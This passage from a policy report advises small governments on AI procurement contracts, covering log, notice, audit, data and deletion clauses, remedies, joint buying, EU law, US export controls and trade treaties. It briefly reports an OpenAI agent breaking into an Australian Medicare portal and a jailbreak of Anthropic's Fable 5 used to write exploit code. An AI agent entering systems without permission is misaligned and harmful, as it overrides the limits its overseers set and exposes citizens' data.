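The log clause can help to detect model substitution. Zava reports that the final version covers recorded routing decisions, from which a ministry could learn that some of its requests went to a cheaper model. It also covers the sources the system retrieved. The clause describes this record as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an auditor can't use it to establish why the model refused a pension. The March draft required contractors to keep the relevant logs for only 90 days after a security incident. A pensions office needs its logs for longer, so it should keep its own copies.

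A ministry can request documents by sending every bidder the same questionnaire. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes one that San José, California, uses to ask vendors of high-risk systems about training and test data, performance and how they update the model. The city's privacy office runs these reviews without its own budget line.

GSA's seven-day notice period for harmful changes starts when the contractor identifies the harm, so the notice comes after the change. A ministry also needs advance notice of planned changes, including changes to filters. Delays by the integrator can shorten the notice a ministry gets of a retirement. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If an integrator had used all of its five business days to pass on the notice, the ministry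 would have had 54 days left. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November too, so a ministry shouldn't keep its only test set in a vendor's tool.

A ministry will find it harder to get the right to send an auditor of its choice. A workable compromise allows one inspection a year and another after a serious incident, with the ministry paying unless the auditor finds a serious breach. The vendor could reject an auditor who works for a competitor. An integrator may well accept these terms, but the developer of a leading model probably won't for a small customer. Trade treaties can also restrict demands for source code.

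GSA's data terms are worth copying almost in full. The March draft banned using government data for "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" AI models, and for advertising or business strategy. The final clause also covers "government usage context", meaning information generated by the government's use of the model that reveals how the government works. For example, if a finance ministry suddenly asked hundreds of questions about devaluing the currency, the number of questions alone would be valuable to a trader.

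When a contract ends, the final clause requires the contractor to delete the government's data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion. Even with that document, the buyer can't verify that no copy remains. Deletion can also destroy evidence, so the ministry should first export everything and check that it can open the files. The March draft required exports in open formats that preserve the links between records. Without those links, a ministry might be unable to tell which of a million messages belonged to the same pensioner.

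### Why incident notice needs a deadline

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the government was not told until September. For about three months, OpenAI did not warn officials that they should find out what the agent had seen, close the security gap or tell patients.

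Contracts often require notice "promptly" or "without undue delay", which lets the vendor judge how long it can wait. GSA's March draft instead required notice within 72 hours of discovering "any confirmed or suspected incident", with daily updates until the contractor resolved it. Covering suspected incidents matters because a company can investigate for months before it confirms one.

The contract also has to define when a problem counts as discovered. A vendor's staff may notice a warning sign without its leaders knowing that it matters, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, so the 72 hours should start when any employee or subcontractor of the vendor notices the problem. Even then, the deadline helps only if the vendor monitors its AI agents well enough to notice problems.

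A notice clause limited to the service the government bought might not have covered the Medicare breach, because the portal was the agent's target. A ministry should ask for notice whenever the vendor's models enter any of the state's systems without permission. A country that isn't a customer has no contract to put this in, so it needs a law that requires the vendor to give notice.

### Remedies that don't need a lawsuit

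A small state will rarely sue an AI developer. With damages limited to a year's fees, a few days of a Californian lawyer's time could cost more than the office could win. An Albanian court's judgment would also be hard to enforce in California. An arbitrator's award is easier to enforce abroad, because the United States, Albania, Rwanda and Chile have joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign awards. But arbitration can cost more than a small contract is worth.

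The ministry needs remedies it can apply itself. It can pay monthly in arrears and withhold a fixed share of the fee for each missed notice. It can suspend the service, as the US government may, or end the contract without penalty and recover any prepayment. If the vendor gives too little notice of a model's retirement, the contract can require the vendor to keep the old model running until the ministry has had its 30 days of testing.

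These remedies work best against an integrator, which may have local assets, want more government work and have provided a bank guarantee, as public tenders often require. The contract should hold the integrator to things it can do, such as forwarding the developer's notices, keeping logs and running the ministry's tests. If the integrator promises that OpenAI will open its records, the ministry has a claim against a company that can't keep that promise.

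A government that pays nothing, as with Rwanda's API credits and the first stage of Chile's agreement, has no fees to withhold. It can still end the arrangement and explain publicly why, which is another reason to secure the right to publish.

### Buying together

American states have had more chances than most governments to negotiate over AI, but they have rarely used them to obtain audit rights. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard legal text made up 77% of them. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3% (about 200 provisions, or fewer than one per contract on average), and terms on fairness and accountability 2.4%.

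These percentages don't measure how strong the terms are. One precise audit clause is worth more than five vague ones, and even a good contract would consist mostly of standard text. But an average of less than one transparency term per contract means that some contracts had none.

Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract for that system nor the contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent performance audits.

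Joint purchasing can spread a weak contract. Through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing programme for American states, one state negotiates a contract and others can adopt it without a new tender. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in a dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center came through this programme. Kim and Kesari argue that the first contract, omissions included, often becomes the template for every member. They don't measure how often members changed it, but the programme is designed to spare them another negotiation. The contracts in the dataset also lasted seven years on average, so an omission could remain long after the model had been replaced.

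Since 1986, members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, a group of small islands, have bought medicines through a joint service that runs the tenders for all of them. Small states could buy AI the same way, but a chatbot, unlike a medicine, has to apply each country's own law in its own language. The joint contract should therefore contain the rights that everyone needs, such as testing, notice and data limits, and each state should add its own accuracy tests and acceptance criteria. Members should be free to strengthen the common terms but not to weaken them. If one member later wins a better term, the others should get it too.

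Small buyers that negotiate together would still have little spending power. Ten pensions offices that each spend $5,000 a year would bring a vendor $50,000, which is trivial to OpenAI. But they would share one good lawyer, and a vendor that publicizes its partnerships with governments may not want ten of them to say publicly that it refused to let them test its product. They can also start from the template vendor agreement offered by the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies and keeps vendors off its procurement committee.

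### What EU law gives without negotiation

The AI Act entitles some buyers in the EU to information that others have to bargain for. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to describe their models' abilities and limits to anyone who builds an AI system on them, and to publish a summary of the training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. An EU agency that built its own chatbot on GPT, as AKSHI did in Albania, would be entitled to the description, but a ministry that only used a finished chatbot would not.

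Vendors of high-risk systems will also have to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations, build in automatic logging, and tell customers when they correct or withdraw a faulty system. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that help authorities decide who qualifies for public benefits count as high-risk. A chatbot that only explains pension forms probably doesn't, and systems that score bids in public tenders aren't on the high-risk list.

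A buyer still needs a 72-hour clause because the Act requires vendors to report serious incidents to regulators, not to each customer. Where personal data are involved, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires a company that processes data for a customer to report breaches to that customer and to allow audits by the customer or its chosen auditor. But these audits cover how the company handles the data, not whether its model gives the right answers.

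States outside the EU can't enforce any of this, but they can use the documents it produces. Anyone can read the published training summaries. The developer has already written the technical description for its European customers, so Rwanda or Chile could ask for the same document with almost no extra work for the vendor. Albania has a stronger position on personal data, because its 2024 data protection law closely follows the GDPR.

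### Is a right worth having if nobody can use it?

Officials might object that audit rights are worthless to a government without auditors. The Philippine parties never reviewed the voting software's code, which is good evidence for this. Zava similarly calls time to test a replacement model "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own tests. Asking for such rights also leaves less room for other demands, since a small buyer can press only a few before the vendor loses interest.

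But the objection applies to some rights much more than to others.

| Right | Who can use it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents and changes | Any official | An address that somebody reads every day, and a plan |
| Suspension and withheld fees | A contract manager | A record of missed deadlines |
| Export of data | A programmer | A trial export before it is urgent |
| Testing and publication | Caseworkers and a programmer | A secret test set |
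| Documents | An official with a questionnaire, then an outside expert | Someone to spot evasive answers |
| Inspection of the vendor's records | A hired auditor | Money and a specific question |

Only the rights in the last two rows require much expertise to use, and a government can hire experts when something goes wrong. It can't add these rights to the contract at that point, because the vendor no longer has a sale to win. During a seven-year contract, a government may also acquire skills it lacked when it signed.

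People outside the government may also need the right to examine a system. Kim and Kesari report that a state agency in Idaho refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret. A contract clause allowing disclosure would have let claimants and their lawyers examine the formula, even if no one at the agency understood it.

Before signing, the ministry should name the person who will use each right, and then test each right during the pilot. It can run 20 test cases on the live service, retrieve one log, export one week of conversations and ask the integrator to send a mock incident notice at the weekend. If nobody at the ministry opens the notice until Tuesday, most of a 72-hour deadline will have passed.

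## How can the vendor's home government limit what a buyer may use or inspect?

A contract binds the vendor but not the vendor's government, which can order the company to cut off foreign customers, hand over their data or keep its technology away from foreign auditors. In June 2026 an American order made a new AI model unavailable to customers worldwide for nearly three weeks. A ministry can't prevent such an order, but it can keep its service running if it has prepared a replacement and practised switching to it.

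### The shutdown of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

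By then it was 11:21 pm in Tirana and Kigali, so an official there who had built a service on Fable 5 would have found the service down on Saturday morning. Anthropic usually promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code. If those tests were sound, the order did little to hinder attackers, although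 Anthropic was not a neutral judge. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Some observers suspected the order had a different motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The motive remains conjecture, but in either case foreign customers lost the model because of a dispute they had no part in.

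American customers got access back first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

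The restored Fable 5 included a new Anthropic filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A government team that had tested Fable 5 in June for writing software would have had to test it again in July.

The conditions also affect where citizens' data go. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has now promised to report malicious activity to the US government. If a filter mistook a foreign ministry's security work for an attack, the report might include some of the ministry's requests. No such case is publicly known, but a ministry should ask the vendor what it would report and whether it would tell the customer.

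Later in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that none of these partners was a foreign organisation. Earlier that month Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. A foreign buyer can't challenge an informal request in court, and may never hear of it.

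Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. None of these accounts mentions a public service that stopped working. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and few ministries could have moved a service onto it that quickly. The same order against a model that governments had used for a year would have done far more damage.

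### Export controls, data orders and sanctions

| Legal route | What it allows | What governments have used it for | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Requiring a licence before foreigners get a product or technology | Chips for Huawei in 2020, two Claude models in 2026 | Cutting off one friendly country's public services |
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | Ordering companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it | Criminal investigations | Obtaining a foreign ministry's conversations with an AI model |
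| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | Requiring organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work | Little public evidence | Collecting foreign customers' data through an AI vendor, or planting hidden behaviour |
| Sanctions | Forbidding companies to serve named people, bodies or countries | Software accounts in Venezuela in 2019 | Withdrawing AI from a whole government |

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. US law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

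Export controls can prevent inspection as well as use. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order would have barred its British staff from testing the model again because they were foreign nationals. It would also have barred an Albanian auditor from examining the weights, even in California. An American evaluator could have done the work, but might have needed a licence to send the technical findings to Albania.

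The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over American investigators' demand for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act covers data that a company controls, wherever they are stored, so using a local cloud region doesn't protect data from an American warrant. But investigators need a warrant or another legal order for particular data, and the Act doesn't permit bulk collection. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had never happened. American intelligence agencies have used a separate surveillance law, Section 702, to obtain foreigners' communications from US companies.

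Western governments often cite China's intelligence law as a reason to avoid Chinese vendors. The law is broadly worded, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies to companies' business abroad, and there is little public evidence either way. It matters most to a ministry that sends its requests to a Chinese company's servers instead of running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

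Sanctions have already disrupted access to ordinary software. In October 2019 Adobe told its Venezuelan customers that it would close their accounts within three weeks because of a US order, then obtained a licence and kept serving them. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court.

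Companies often go further than a government requires, as Anthropic did when it cut off Americans too. They do so because the penalties for a breach are heavy and sorting permitted customers from forbidden ones takes time. A vendor has little reason to spend money on lawyers to keep serving a small country.

### Can a trade treaty stop a government from asking for code?

On 26 October 2025 the United States signed trade agreements with Malaysia (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025) and Cambodia (World Trade Institute, *Cambodia*). The agreements forbid the Malaysian and Cambodian governments from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business in their countries.

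| | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and courts | May demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or case | The same |
| Government purchasing | Outside the ban | No exception |
| Commercially negotiated contracts | May include terms on source code | No exception |
| Software for critical infrastructure | The state may require access where needed to keep it working | No exception |
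| US export controls | Malaysia must align with all that are in force | Cambodia aligns case by case, at US request |

A Malaysian ministry could therefore demand source code in a tender. A Cambodian ministry could argue that a tender sets conditions for selling to the government, not for doing business in Cambodia, but the agreement doesn't settle this.

The exception for regulators is narrower than the ban. A model's weights and training methods could count as "technology" or "proprietary knowledge", but the exception mentions only source code and the algorithms in it. A regulator that demanded the weights might therefore breach either agreement, even during an investigation. The ban doesn't affect behavioural testing.

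Neither agreement sets up a tribunal to decide such questions. Each side may respond to a suspected breach under its own law, which for the United States could mean new tariffs, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *US Agreement with Cambodia to Enhance Certainty, Enforcement in Bilateral Trade* (2025) points out. Cambodian officials may decide that inspecting source code isn't worth the risk to the country's exports, even if they think the text allows it.

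The Malaysian agreement does not appear to be in force. The trade ministry said it takes effect only after both governments exchange written notices (The Star, *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI*, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal, and in March the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared it no longer applicable. He seemed to back away from that the next day, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, which considers it debatable whether the ruling affects the non-tariff articles. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reported that neither side had formally ended the agreement. In late November Johari was still negotiating to keep tariffs at or below the agreement's 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026), so parts of the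 deal may return.

Cambodia's agreement also needed domestic approval when the two leaders signed it. Digital Policy Alert's *United States-Cambodia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including provisions on technology transfer requirements* (2025), a tracker entry, lists the agreement as adopted but gives no effective date.

Older treaties have similar articles. The CPTPP, a 2018 trade pact whose members include Chile and Malaysia, forbids governments to demand source code as a condition for selling software, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes government purchasing. The United States never joined, so the pact wouldn't protect OpenAI's code in Chile. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada covers more software and adds algorithms, but it also excludes government purchasing and makes an exception for regulators and courts. In 2023 the United States stopped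 supporting such rules at the World Trade Organization, partly to keep its freedom to regulate technology companies, but it now supports them again.

Critics such as the legal scholar Kristina Irion argue that these articles can obstruct outside audits of AI. The exceptions typically cover public authorities with a specific case, so a law that opened every high-risk system to university researchers might violate the treaty. Software companies reply that governments have used demands for code to pass trade secrets to local competitors, and that regulators keep the access they need. The critics have the better argument about general audit laws, but for a ministry buying a model, the vendor's refusal is usually a bigger obstacle than any treaty. A small state now negotiating with Washington should ask for the same exception for government purchasing that Malaysia has.

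### Precautions that keep the service running

| Precaution | Order against one new model | Restriction on all vendors from one country | Sanctions on the buyer's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same vendor | Worked in June 2026 | No help | No help |
| A second vendor from the same country | Probably works | No help | No help |
| A second vendor from another country | Works | Works | Works if that country doesn't join the sanctions |
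| An open-weight model on the state's own machines | Works | Works | Works until the hardware fails |
| Officials deciding cases without AI | Works | Works | Works |

The easiest precaution is to avoid the newest models. Both American restrictions in June affected models that were days old or not yet on general release. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a pensions chatbot seldom needs a model that new. Greenberg Traurig warns that software which automatically adopts a vendor's latest model is especially exposed, which is another reason to use a fixed, dated version.

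A second American vendor offers little protection against US restrictions, because the US government restricted two companies' models within the same month. The second supplier should come from another country, or the office should prepare an open-weight model and arrange in advance to rent chips to run it. The chips should belong to a company outside the first vendor's home country, since the US government could restrict an American cloud host as easily as an American developer.

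None of this protects data that the vendor already holds. The office can reduce that risk only by sending less data, for instance by removing names and identity numbers before a request leaves its network, and by having the vendor store as little as possible.

The office also needs a procedure that works without any model. The June shutdown covered 12 working days. Suppose the pensions office receives 5,000 applications a month, or about 238 per working day, and has three caseworkers who can each decide 24 a day. During such a shutdown, about 2,860 applications would arrive and the caseworkers would decide 864, leaving a backlog of about 2,000. The office should therefore choose in advance which cases come first, such as applicants with no other income, and whether it can make provisional payments to the rest. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a page of fixed answers to the most common questions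 and a telephone line with enough staff.

### Rehearsing the switch

Twice a year, the office could do the following.

1. The programmer lists every place where the office's software calls the model, including calls through the integrator. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings as well, because any of these can lead to a suspended model.
2. The programmer adapts the prompts to the replacement model and runs the office's secret test cases on it.
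3. On a quiet day, the programmer blocks the connection to the vendor without telling the caseworkers when. The office records how long it takes to notice, to decide and to switch.
4. The replacement handles live work for half a day, and caseworkers check a random sample of its answers before the office sends them.
5. For the next two hours the office blocks the replacement too, and staff work from paper files and the fixed answers.
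6. The programmer restores the usual model and repeats the monthly check for changes. After a real shutdown the office should rerun all its test cases too.

The replacement doesn't have to match the usual model at every task. If it explains forms well but makes twice as many mistakes about eligibility, the office can use it to explain forms and have a caseworker answer questions about eligibility.

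One rehearsal a year should start on a Friday night, as the June order arrived on a Friday night. It will show whether switching from the usual model depends on one programmer who may be on holiday. The office should also log whether the usual model, the replacement or a caseworker handled each case, in case a pensioner later appeals.
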